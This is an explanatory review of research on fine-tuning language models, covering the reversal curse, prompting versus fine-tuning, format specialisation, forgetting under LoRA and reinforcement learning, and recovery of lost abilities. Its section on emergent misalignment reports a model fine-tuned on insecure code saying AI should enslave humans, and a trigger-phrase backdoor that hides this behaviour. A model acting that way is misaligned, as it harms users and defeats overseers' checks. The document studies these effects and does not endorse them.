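| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model could often say what she had done, but it couldn't say who had directed "A Journey Through Time". It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data.

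The training loss helps explain this. On a sentence with the name first, it includes the term

−log p(description | name)

and gradient descent raises that probability. The reverse question depends on p(name | description), which appears nowhere in the loss for that sentence. People treat the two orders as the same fact, but for a network that predicts the next token they are separate predictions, and improving one need not improve the other.

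The failure was hard to fix. Berglund and colleagues tried several model sizes, a much larger dataset and additional facts that appeared in both orders, and none of these helped. They also froze the weights of a Llama model and trained only a soft prompt, and this failed too. The cause is therefore not that fine-tuning damages the original weights. Models also seem to learn facts this way in pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. (That test is less conclusive, since the researchers couldn't check what was in GPT-4's training data.)

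Changing how a model trains can reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal test for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in gaps in a text, compared with 0 per cent for Llama. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) offers an explanation for another kind of model that fills in hidden words. What such a model learns about a name can remain usable when the name and the description swap places.

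A fact in the prompt doesn't have this problem. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented people by both methods. The test had the model choose among four names by comparing their probabilities. For Daphne Barrington, it worked like this:

1. **Fine-tuning.** The training data include the sentence with her name first. They also describe a second group of people in both orders. At the test, the model receives the description of the director of "A Journey Through Time" and has to complete it with a name. It almost always chooses a wrong one.
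2. **Prompting.** The model receives the whole training set in its prompt, followed by the same test. The sentence about Barrington is now part of the input, so the model can look for the film's title and take the name from the same sentence. It is nearly always right.
3. **Fine-tuning on added inferences.** Before training, a prompted model rewrites each sentence in other ways, including in reverse. It can thus produce "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". The researchers add these sentences to the training data and fine-tune again. The test now asks for a fact in an order that the model has trained on, and it does about as well as with prompting.

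Guessing at random among four names would be right about 25 per cent of the time. Gemini scored close to that before fine-tuning and close to zero afterwards, so fine-tuning had taught it something misleading. In the training data, only the names of people in the second group ever came after a description, and the model tended to choose those names whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects both the model's failure to reverse the facts and this spurious correlation.

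The third method closes the gap, but fine-tuning still doesn't reverse anything. The prompted model does the reasoning, and fine-tuning stores the result.

The reversal curse is also weaker when facts are richly connected. Lampinen and colleagues built a network of 110 categories with real-world properties and relations, then replaced the words with nonsense so that the model couldn't already know the answers. With the real words restored, a test might train a model on "birds include eagles" and ask it to recognise that eagles are a type of bird. If the training data also mention that eagles have wings, the model has another way to connect eagles to birds. On this dataset, ordinary fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals, and prompting did only moderately better than fine-tuning. When the training data had just one fact about a category and the test asked what followed from it, prompting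 hardly helped.

These experiments used one family of models, and the advantage of prompting depended on the model's size, the names used and the number of examples. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some tests, including those that required combining two statements. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made prompting considerably worse even for the larger model. In a preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure, prompting did better when there were few examples, but adding more barely helped it, while fine-tuning steadily improved.

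### Learning an artificial grammar

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that the earlier results conflict because the comparisons were unfair. They set three conditions for a fair comparison.

The task should have a precise definition. In ordinary language, researchers can't say exactly what counts as out-of-distribution, and a model may have come across public test questions in pretraining. Models may also interpret an instruction differently. Ghosh and colleagues therefore used artificial languages and gave no instructions. Their main language consists of strings of digits, and its grammar includes rules like these:

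```
X → 3 1   or   1 2 3
Y → 6 5   or   6 4 5
Z → 9 8 7   or   8 7
W → X Z Y   or   Z Y X
```

These rules allow W to produce 3 1 8 7 6 5 but not 3 1 8 7 6 6. Further rules combine pieces like this into longer strings.

Both methods should also have the same resources. The researchers gave each method the same strings, from 1 to 1,024, or as many as fitted in the prompt. They varied the number of training passes for fine-tuning and the number of times the examples were repeated for prompting, then compared each method's best result. They didn't equalise computation, which the two methods need at different stages.

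The third condition is a score that means the same thing for both methods. A fine-tuned model might give every string, correct or not, a higher probability than a prompted model does. The researchers therefore checked whether a model gives correct strings higher probabilities than strings with a single error. Their score, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct string a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

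The experiments covered 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied much more, averaging 0.78 for the Qwen models, 0.64 for OPT and 0.61 for Pythia with up to 32 examples. Larger or newer models weren't always better. For example, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters beat Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Changing the digits to tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text hurt prompting most, even though the grammar stayed the same. Fine-tuning was ahead in-distribution for most models, and prompting came close for only a few.

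For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed one to five rules after the model had learned the original language. The first change turned 1 2 3 into 1 3 2. Both methods performed about equally well, and did well only on the language with a single change.

This is an unusual kind of generalisation because the rules themselves change. In HANS, the task stays the same and the sentences change, so a model that has truly learned the task should succeed. Here, a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly should assign 1 3 2 a low probability. The tie shows that neither method transfers much to a different grammar, but it's weak evidence about whether either learns shortcuts. It also doesn't justify the paper's advice to prefer prompting for out-of-distribution languages.

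Some of Ghosh and colleagues' criticisms of earlier work are better supported. They note that studies favouring fine-tuning, including the one in which T-Few beat GPT-3, often compared models of different sizes or gave the methods different numbers of examples. Some studies favouring prompting trained the fine-tuned model only briefly, one for a single pass through the data and another for two to five. In the grammar experiments, the best number of passes was typically about 7 for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3, so such short training could easily have decided the result.

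Ghosh and colleagues' objection to how Mosbach and colleagues scored the models is less convincing. The earlier study counted an answer as correct if the right label was more probable than the wrong one, which already compares a correct output with an incorrect one. Ghosh and colleagues scored their own check on MNLI in much the same way. In that check, fine-tuning did better on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, which fits the earlier study but differs from the tie on grammars. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to contaminated data and vague distributions, but it could equally be because a new kind of text and a changed grammar are different problems.

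### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the model has to learn. To recognise entailment, it mostly needs abilities it already has from pretraining, such as telling subjects from objects. A few examples can bring these out through either prompting or fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did so at least as well with OPT and Pythia. Pretraining can't supply a new fact about Daphne Barrington, however. Prompting keeps the sentence stating that fact available for any question, while fine-tuning mainly makes the sentence easier to complete in its original order. Fine-tuning is good at extracting patterns that recur in every example, such as a grammar, especially when there are more examples than fit in a prompt.

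Fine-tuning on instructions works somewhat like fine-tuning on facts. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a program's code alone doesn't teach it to carry out the program. When the training also included other programs, each with both code and worked examples, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters could learn a new program from its code alone about as well as from 100 worked examples. It was still less reliable than when the code was in the prompt.

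Which method generalises better also depends on the model. Mosbach and colleagues tested OPT and Pythia, which were among the weaker in-context learners in the grammar experiments. Their results may therefore underestimate how well prompting would do with a better model, as the tie at 30 billion parameters also suggests. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a much stronger in-context learner, but nobody has run the HANS comparison on it with both methods. No study has yet given a current frontier model the same classification examples through both methods and tested it for shortcuts.

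Prompting also lets a model do more computation on the examples when it answers a question. In the experiment on invented people, the prompted model could search the whole dataset for every answer, while the fine-tuned model had only the question. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models do better if they can reason before answering. After reinforcement learning, a model could suggest possible names and then recall what it knew about each, which turns a reversed question into several questions in the trained direction. This recovered some of the reversed facts, but having the facts in the prompt still worked best. The paper also found that the benefit of adding inferences to the training data didn't carry over to new bodies of knowledge for which nobody had generated inferences.

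Users can also combine the methods by fine-tuning a model and then putting examples in its prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Contrast Matters*, using four open models on translation and other tasks. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models made less use of the prompt. When the prompt contained an example very similar to the test sentence, the fine-tuned models translated worse than the original models did with the same prompt.

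Training with examples in the input can prevent this, depending on the examples. If they were random, the model learned to ignore them. If they were always similar to the test item, the model tended to copy from them and did worse when no similar example was available. A mixture of related and unrelated examples worked best overall, because the model learned the task in its weights and could still learn from its prompt.

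## What happens to a model's other abilities when it is fine-tuned on one task?

A fine-tuned model that relies less on its prompt may also stop doing other tasks, because the prompt is the only indication of which task the user wants. In the worst cases, a model gives the trained task's answers to almost every prompt after a few hundred training steps. Other fine-tuned models keep nearly all their earlier abilities.

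### "True" or "False" to everything

In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual Google model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on RTE, the entailment dataset, with "True" and "False" as the only answers. RTE has 2,490 training examples and each step used 64 of them, so 1,000 steps amounted to about 26 passes through the data. They also tested the model on other tasks during training, with one solved example in each prompt.

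After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90 per cent of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99 per cent of its attempts to translate English into German were also "True" or "False". Wang and colleagues named this format specialisation. They use "format" to mean whatever the training outputs have in common, such as language, length, style and punctuation.

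The table compares the original model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained in the ordinary way and one with the researchers' remedy, ProMoT.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE | ProMoT on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB, another entailment test (accuracy) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Trivia questions (exact match) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
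| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on RTE reduced scores on six of the eight other tasks to almost zero. The two exceptions, CB and WiC, have nearly the same answer format as RTE, and CB improved by 27 points. This gain offset most of the losses, so the average score across the eight tasks fell only from 17.5 to 15.4 even though the model had stopped doing most of them.

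### Why the model learns the format first

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model learns to write "True" or "False" before it learns when each is correct. To test this, they shuffled the labels in a copy of RTE. The shuffled labels still have the right format but are unrelated to the sentences, so a model can learn only the format from them.

For the same batch of sentences, the researchers then calculated the gradient with the real labels, g, and with the shuffled ones, g_format. They compared the directions of the two gradients using the cosine of the angle between them:

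cos = (g · g_format) / (‖g‖ ‖g_format‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients from real and meaningless labels point the same way, and 0 when their directions are unrelated. It was close to 1 before the first training step, so real labels were about to change the weights in almost the same way as meaningless ones. After 400 steps, the cosine had dropped to about 0.2, and the model was answering nearly all trivia questions with "True" or "False".

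The loss function makes this order likely. To give the correct label, a model has to give one of the two labels and also pick the right one, so the loss on one example splits into two terms:

−log p(correct) = −log p("True" or "False") − log p(correct | "True" or "False")

Suppose the base model gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.001 each (invented numbers). The format term is then 6.2 and the other term only 0.7. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the format term, which is why the two gradients are so similar at the start. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to make both words more probable after any input, and nothing in the training data penalizes this.

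### ProMoT: keeping the format out of the weights

ProMoT, short for "prompt tuning with model tuning", has two stages:

1. **Train a soft prompt.** The researchers freeze the model and train 100 prompt vectors on RTE for 5,000 steps. With these vectors in front of the input, the frozen model learns to answer "True" or "False".
2. **Train the model.** They freeze the soft prompt, leave it in front of every input, and fine-tune the model's own weights for up to 1,000 steps. The format term is already small, so the weights change mainly to reduce the rest of the loss.

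The user keeps the soft prompt for RTE questions and removes it for everything else. The improvement on RTE was tiny, since the difference between 92.1 and 92.8 per cent is two questions out of 277. But the model answered as many trivia questions as before fine-tuning, and its summaries were slightly better. Translation into German still got worse, so the soft prompt doesn't preserve every ability.

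Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5 on translation from English into French, and these results are even more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 41.8 BLEU on French and ProMoT gave 41.3. On German, the ordinary model's score fell from 4.0 to 0.7, partly because it tended to write French when the prompt asked for German. The ProMoT model's score rose to 15.5, and its score on Romanian rose from 1.8 to 18.5. Practice with French had evidently made the model better at translating in general. With ordinary fine-tuning, the habit of writing French hid that improvement, so a low score on another task can conceal a gain in the underlying skill. (Whether an ability that seems lost is still in the weights is a wider question, and researchers have several ways to test it.)

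The order of the two stages matters. When the researchers trained the soft prompt and the weights on RTE at the same time, trivia accuracy stayed below 1 per cent. Attaching an untrained random prompt didn't help, and neither did putting a solved example in front of every training input. LoRA also worked less well than the soft prompt in the first stage. After training on French, the LoRA version answered about 5 per cent of trivia questions correctly, compared with 13.6 per cent for the soft-prompt version.

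More varied training data prevented some of the damage even without ProMoT. After ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and French translation together, mT5 answered 15.8 per cent of trivia questions correctly, close to its original 17.6. A model trained on two formats has to use the input to select the right one. But mT5's scores on summaries and German translation were still below 1, so training on two formats did not preserve all of its other abilities.

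mT5 may also have been unusually easy to damage. It was a weak model to begin with on most of these tasks, as its 4 BLEU on German shows. Wang and colleagues repeated the French experiment with the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google model that predicts the next token as GPT models do. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced PaLM's trivia accuracy from 44.7 to 37.1 per cent, while the same task had reduced mT5's from 17.6 to 0.03. PaLM's German, however, fell from 23.9 BLEU to 3.8.

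### Recent models that lost little

Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with LoRA to extract names from text by copying each sentence with tags around the names. They also checked how this affected two of the models' other abilities.

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 40.2 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
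| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68.8 | 67.1 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 84.7 | 80.4 | 76.6 | 79.6 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 70.7 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 33.2 | 58.7 | 15.7 | 61.1 |

Excluding DROP, the changes range from a 4.3-point loss to a 3.0-point gain. The maths result is the best evidence that the models had not specialised in the training format, because a model has to write a solution to each problem. The multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence, because software can score them by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers without the model writing anything.

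The gains on DROP are 25.5 and 45.3 points. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training on names made the models better at finding answers, because many answers in DROP are names. But fine-tuning may mostly have taught the models to copy a short piece of the passage, which would raise their scores because a correct answer gets a low F1 score if it is part of a long explanation. The low starting scores support this explanation, since GPT-3 scored 23.6 on DROP without examples in 2020, and it would be surprising if Qwen2.5 understood the passages less well. If so, the same process that ruined mT5's trivia answers raised the DROP scores, because here the new format happened to suit the test.

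Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used more varied data. They fine-tuned 14 base models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They used LoRA and made a single pass through Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, all described in words.

They report that fine-tuning measurably weakened abilities far from the training data. It mostly helped on nearby tasks. They tested eight of the models on 18 experiments outside Psych-101, and the average loss on the participants' choices fell for all eight models.

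Smaller models did worse on the new experiments, and some did worse than they had before fine-tuning. In one experiment, a Stroop test, people typically name the colour of a word's ink and ignore its meaning. Fine-tuning raised the loss on this test from 0.28 to 0.63 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.29 to 0.45 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The loss of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 0.21 to 0.15. But the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, also improved, so size can't fully explain the difference.

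Oh and Gobet's results also show a much larger drop in performance for Socrates, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that another research group had fine-tuned on social science surveys. On Psych-101, Socrates had an average loss of 15.1, compared with 0.9 for a base Llama of the same size and about 1.0 for random guessing. A loss of 15.1 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

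Wrong predictions alone can't explain such a number. One of the experiments records only the trials on which people pressed a button, so only one answer is possible. The base Llama had a loss of 0.00 on this experiment, and Socrates had 12.6. Socrates must have given nearly all its probability to text that wasn't a permitted answer. This looks like format specialisation, although Oh and Gobet don't describe it that way. Be.FM, another Llama fine-tuned on behavioural data, had an average loss of only 0.99.

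### Why the losses differ so much

The experiments on mT5 and on name extraction differ in many ways. mT5 learned to write one of two words, while the name-extraction models had to write a different sentence every time. Wang and colleagues changed all the weights and made about 26 passes through a small dataset, while Zhan and colleagues used LoRA and made two passes. mT5 was a base model with little ability to follow prompts. Judging by its starting score in maths, the Llama model was probably the instruction-tuned version, which had already been trained to switch between tasks and formats.

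Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but using a newer model is not enough to prevent forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on exam questions from MMLU. The model gained 11.1 points on the exam questions but lost an average of 38.5 points on other tasks. In Zhan and colleagues' study, a Llama 3.1 model of the same size lost at most 4.3 points on any test.

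Part of this difference comes from the choice of tests. Chen and colleagues included two tests of whether a model handles harmful requests safely, an ability that fine-tuning often damages. They also usually used a learning rate five times as high (0.0001 compared with 0.00002). When they lowered it in some experiments, the models forgot less but also learned less, even with more passes through the data.

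### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA is an obvious way to limit forgetting because it restricts how training can change each weight matrix. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics, using both instructions with answers and billions of tokens of ordinary text. They measured forgetting by tracking the models' scores on common-sense reasoning and science questions.

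At commonly used ranks, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned substantially less. Raising the rank increased both learning and forgetting. LoRA also preserved the model's original abilities better than weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, and kept its outputs more varied.

The results don't settle whether LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than full fine-tuning, or only changes the model less. Stopping full fine-tuning early can also reduce forgetting, but this lowers the score on the new task. Biderman and colleagues found that the trade-off was often similar for the two methods. In programming, however, some LoRA models matched a fully fine-tuned model on the new task and forgot less.

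They also found that full fine-tuning's changes to the weight matrices had a rank 10 to 100 times as high as typical LoRA settings allow. This may explain why LoRA fell behind on these large datasets. But low rank can't explain why Zhan and colleagues' models forgot so little, because their rank of 256 is high for LoRA. Their low learning rate and short training are more likely reasons.

### Learning from the model's own answers

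Ordinary (supervised) fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. Researchers call those answers on-policy data because the current version of the model produced them.

Chen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same question and favours those with higher rewards. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. The table gives the change in percentage points on the trained task and the average drop on other tasks. A negative drop is a small improvement.

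| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, exam questions | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
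| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases. It gained more than twice as much as supervised training on the arithmetic puzzles, so the low forgetting wasn't because it learned less. However, it was about 7 points behind supervised training on following instructions in both models.

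In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools. To avoid favouring a method that happened to have better settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping other abilities. As supervised models got better at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests fell, most sharply when they were trained on maths. The scores of models trained with reinforcement learning hardly changed.

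Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a prompt x and possible answers y, it is

KL(base ‖ tuned) = Σ_y p_base(y | x) log [ p_base(y | x) / p_tuned(y | x) ]

The KL divergence between two models is zero if they give every answer the same probability. Suppose a question has two correct answers, "12" and "twelve", and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.01 and 0.99, the divergence is 2.09. Both fine-tuned models are always right, but the second differs much more from the base model.

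The researchers averaged this quantity over prompts from the new task, so a developer can measure it without knowing which old abilities are at risk. This is useful because a language model has too many abilities to test them all.

To study the relationship in detail, they trained a small network to recognise pictures of digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing.

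In this experiment, KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent. Some networks forgot little even though their weights changed a lot, and others did the reverse. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71 per cent of the variation.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose the base model gives the correct answers "12" and "twelve" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, and the wrong answer "15" a probability of 0.25. If training removes "15" and keeps the other two in proportion, their probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that this is the closest distribution to the base model that contains only correct answers. Supervised data in which the answer is always "twelve"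 would instead push the probability of "twelve" towards 1.

The researchers also proved that reinforcement learning ends at the closest correct solution under certain assumptions, but neural networks don't satisfy all of these assumptions in general. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the tuned model to the base model. Measured this way, the closest correct distribution in the example is 0.29 away, and answering only "twelve" is 1.20 away. In the digit experiment, this measure predicted forgetting almost as well, accounting for 93 per cent of the variation.

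Two further experiments support the explanation. Unlike supervised training, reinforcement learning usually also makes wrong answers less probable. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions, with and without on-policy data and with and without learning from wrong answers. Only the on-policy data clearly affected forgetting. In the digit experiment, they also calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so supervised training doesn't have to cause much forgetting if the answers are close to what the model would have given anyway.

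The two papers are hard to reconcile on this last point, however. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions before fine-tuning, discarded the wrong answers and used the rest as supervised data. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that those answers come from the correct distribution closest to the original model. The models should therefore have forgotten little, but they forgot a great deal. This may be because two training passes over a fixed set of answers make those exact answers too probable, which moves the model further than the data require. Chen and colleagues also report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

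They found that supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each pass, and the model matched or beat the one trained on the larger Llama's answers. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step. They also ruled out the idea that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama to follow instructions.

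On-policy training can't always replace supervised training, because if the model never produces a correct answer, there is nothing to reward. Rewarding GPT-2's rare successes would have been a hopeless way to teach it to translate into French. On-policy training preserves old abilities because it builds on what the model already does, but this also limits how quickly it can teach something new.

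### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, although developers usually expect it to help. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2 per cent lower on several standard tests.

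The researchers attribute this to weights that become more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. In experiments with much smaller models, they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Random noise has no task or output format, so format specialisation can't explain this result.

A difference of 2 per cent is small next to the losses of 30 points or more in some of Chen and colleagues' experiments. A long pretraining run doesn't always lead to a large loss either. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, and Zhan and colleagues' version still kept most of its abilities. Sensitive weights matter less if training changes them only slightly. Springer and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can limit the loss, though the model may also learn less.

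### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also add behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what someone could do when bored.

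About 20 per cent of the model's answers to a selected set of these questions were misaligned, here meaning hostile or harmful to people. For example, the model suggested dangerous activities to a bored user, and elsewhere wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Several other models showed the effect too, though often more weakly.

The researchers trained other versions of the model to find the cause. A version trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, so training on code isn't enough to cause misalignment. Another version was trained on insecure code that users had asked for, for instance to teach a class on computer security, and it didn't become misaligned either. The insecure code therefore can't be the whole cause, and it seems to matter whether the answer harms a user who doesn't expect it. One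 plausible explanation is that fine-tuning made the model more likely to write like a malicious person in general, because that also makes hidden security flaws more probable. The experiments fit this explanation but don't prove it.

The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more often when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled its training data. But it also gave them in ordinary prose, so the change wasn't limited to that format.

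Tests of skills such as maths or translation wouldn't reveal a change like this, and even a test for misalignment can miss it. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model often gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was in the prompt, but seemed normal otherwise.

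## Are the lost abilities erased, or only harder to reach?

When a fine-tuned model answers "Positive" to a request for a French translation, training may have damaged the features that translation depends on (the patterns of internal values that a network calculates from text). Or the features may still work, and training may have changed only when the network uses them. The mT5 experiment on French supports the second explanation, because the model's German improved once the researchers kept the tendency to write French out of the weights.

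The two explanations predict different results when someone tries to get the ability back:

| Attempted recovery | If training damaged the features | If training changed only their use |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | Fails with any wording | Works if the new wording looks unlike the training task |
| Brief retraining on a few old examples | Brings back little beyond those examples | Brings back the whole ability |
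| Mixing the old weights with the new | Restores the ability only as the new skill fades | Restores the ability while most of the new skill survives |

If a reworded prompt gets a fine-tuned model to translate again, that is the clearest evidence that the ability was not erased, because the new wording contains no information about how to translate. Failing to find such a prompt is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since nobody can try every wording.

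### A change in which task the model infers

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed a version of the second explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They suggested that a language model implicitly infers from the prompt which task it is facing, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the trained task. The probability of an answer is then a sum over possible tasks:

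p(answer | prompt) = Σ_task p(task | prompt) × p(answer | task, prompt)

Suppose a base model asked for a translation attempts one 90 per cent of the time, and half of its attempts are good (these numbers are invented). It succeeds 45 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning on film reviews lowers the chance of an attempt to 2 per cent, the model succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, even though half of its attempts are still good.

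To test this, Kotha and colleagues used conjugate prompting, which means rewriting prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data but require the same ability. Most fine-tuning data are in English, so one way to do this is to translate the prompt into another language. The method recovered some of the lost abilities, so the models must still have had them.

In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for the network's internal representation of the task it infers. They fine-tuned four Llama and Mistral chat models on sequences of tasks. For each task, they found the ten attention heads that contributed most to producing correct answers from solved examples, and added up their average outputs. This sum, called a function vector, works as an internal label for the task.

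Adding the original model's vector for HellaSwag, the text-continuation test, to one layer of a fine-tuned model raised its HellaSwag score by an average of 7.3 points. Subtracting the vector of the task the model had just learned raised one HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. The subtraction is better evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning, because it adds nothing from the original model. But all four models had scored above 57 before fine-tuning, so the recovery was incomplete. The researchers also tried five layers and reported the best result, which somewhat inflates the gains compared with a single attempt.

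Some scores recovered without any intervention. Llama 2's score for counting objects fell to 67 per cent of its original value after training on the second task in a sequence, then rose to 122 per cent two tasks later. Training on other tasks is unlikely to have rebuilt an erased counting ability, so the ability was probably still there.

One result doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which solved examples in the prompt should make the right task easier to infer. After fine-tuning on classification tasks, the smaller Llama 2's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples, but from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted how the model infers a task from examples, so the examples also led it to the task it was fine-tuned on.

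### Thin changes that a little training reverses

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used artificial tasks so that they knew exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they pretrained a small transformer to count certain letters in a string, mostly the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right by counting the a's as before and adding one.

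The fine-tuned models seemed to keep the old ability and add what the researchers call a wrapper on top of it. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, the researchers could restore the ability to count a's by deleting 5 to 15 neurons (single units of the network), and the model then got worse at the new task. This is strong evidence that the old ability had survived, since deleting neurons can't teach a network to count. The researchers could also still use a simple classifier to read the number of a's from the network's internal values.

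Retraining gave less clear-cut results. Models that had been trained to count b's often enough in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Models that had hardly seen b in pretraining needed about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 needed by a model that had never learned to count a's.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. One of these models put a twist in 12 per cent of its stories. When the researchers retrained it to write twists, the figure reached 56 per cent after 30 steps. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12 per cent, but reached only 31 per cent after 30 steps and 44 per cent after 300.

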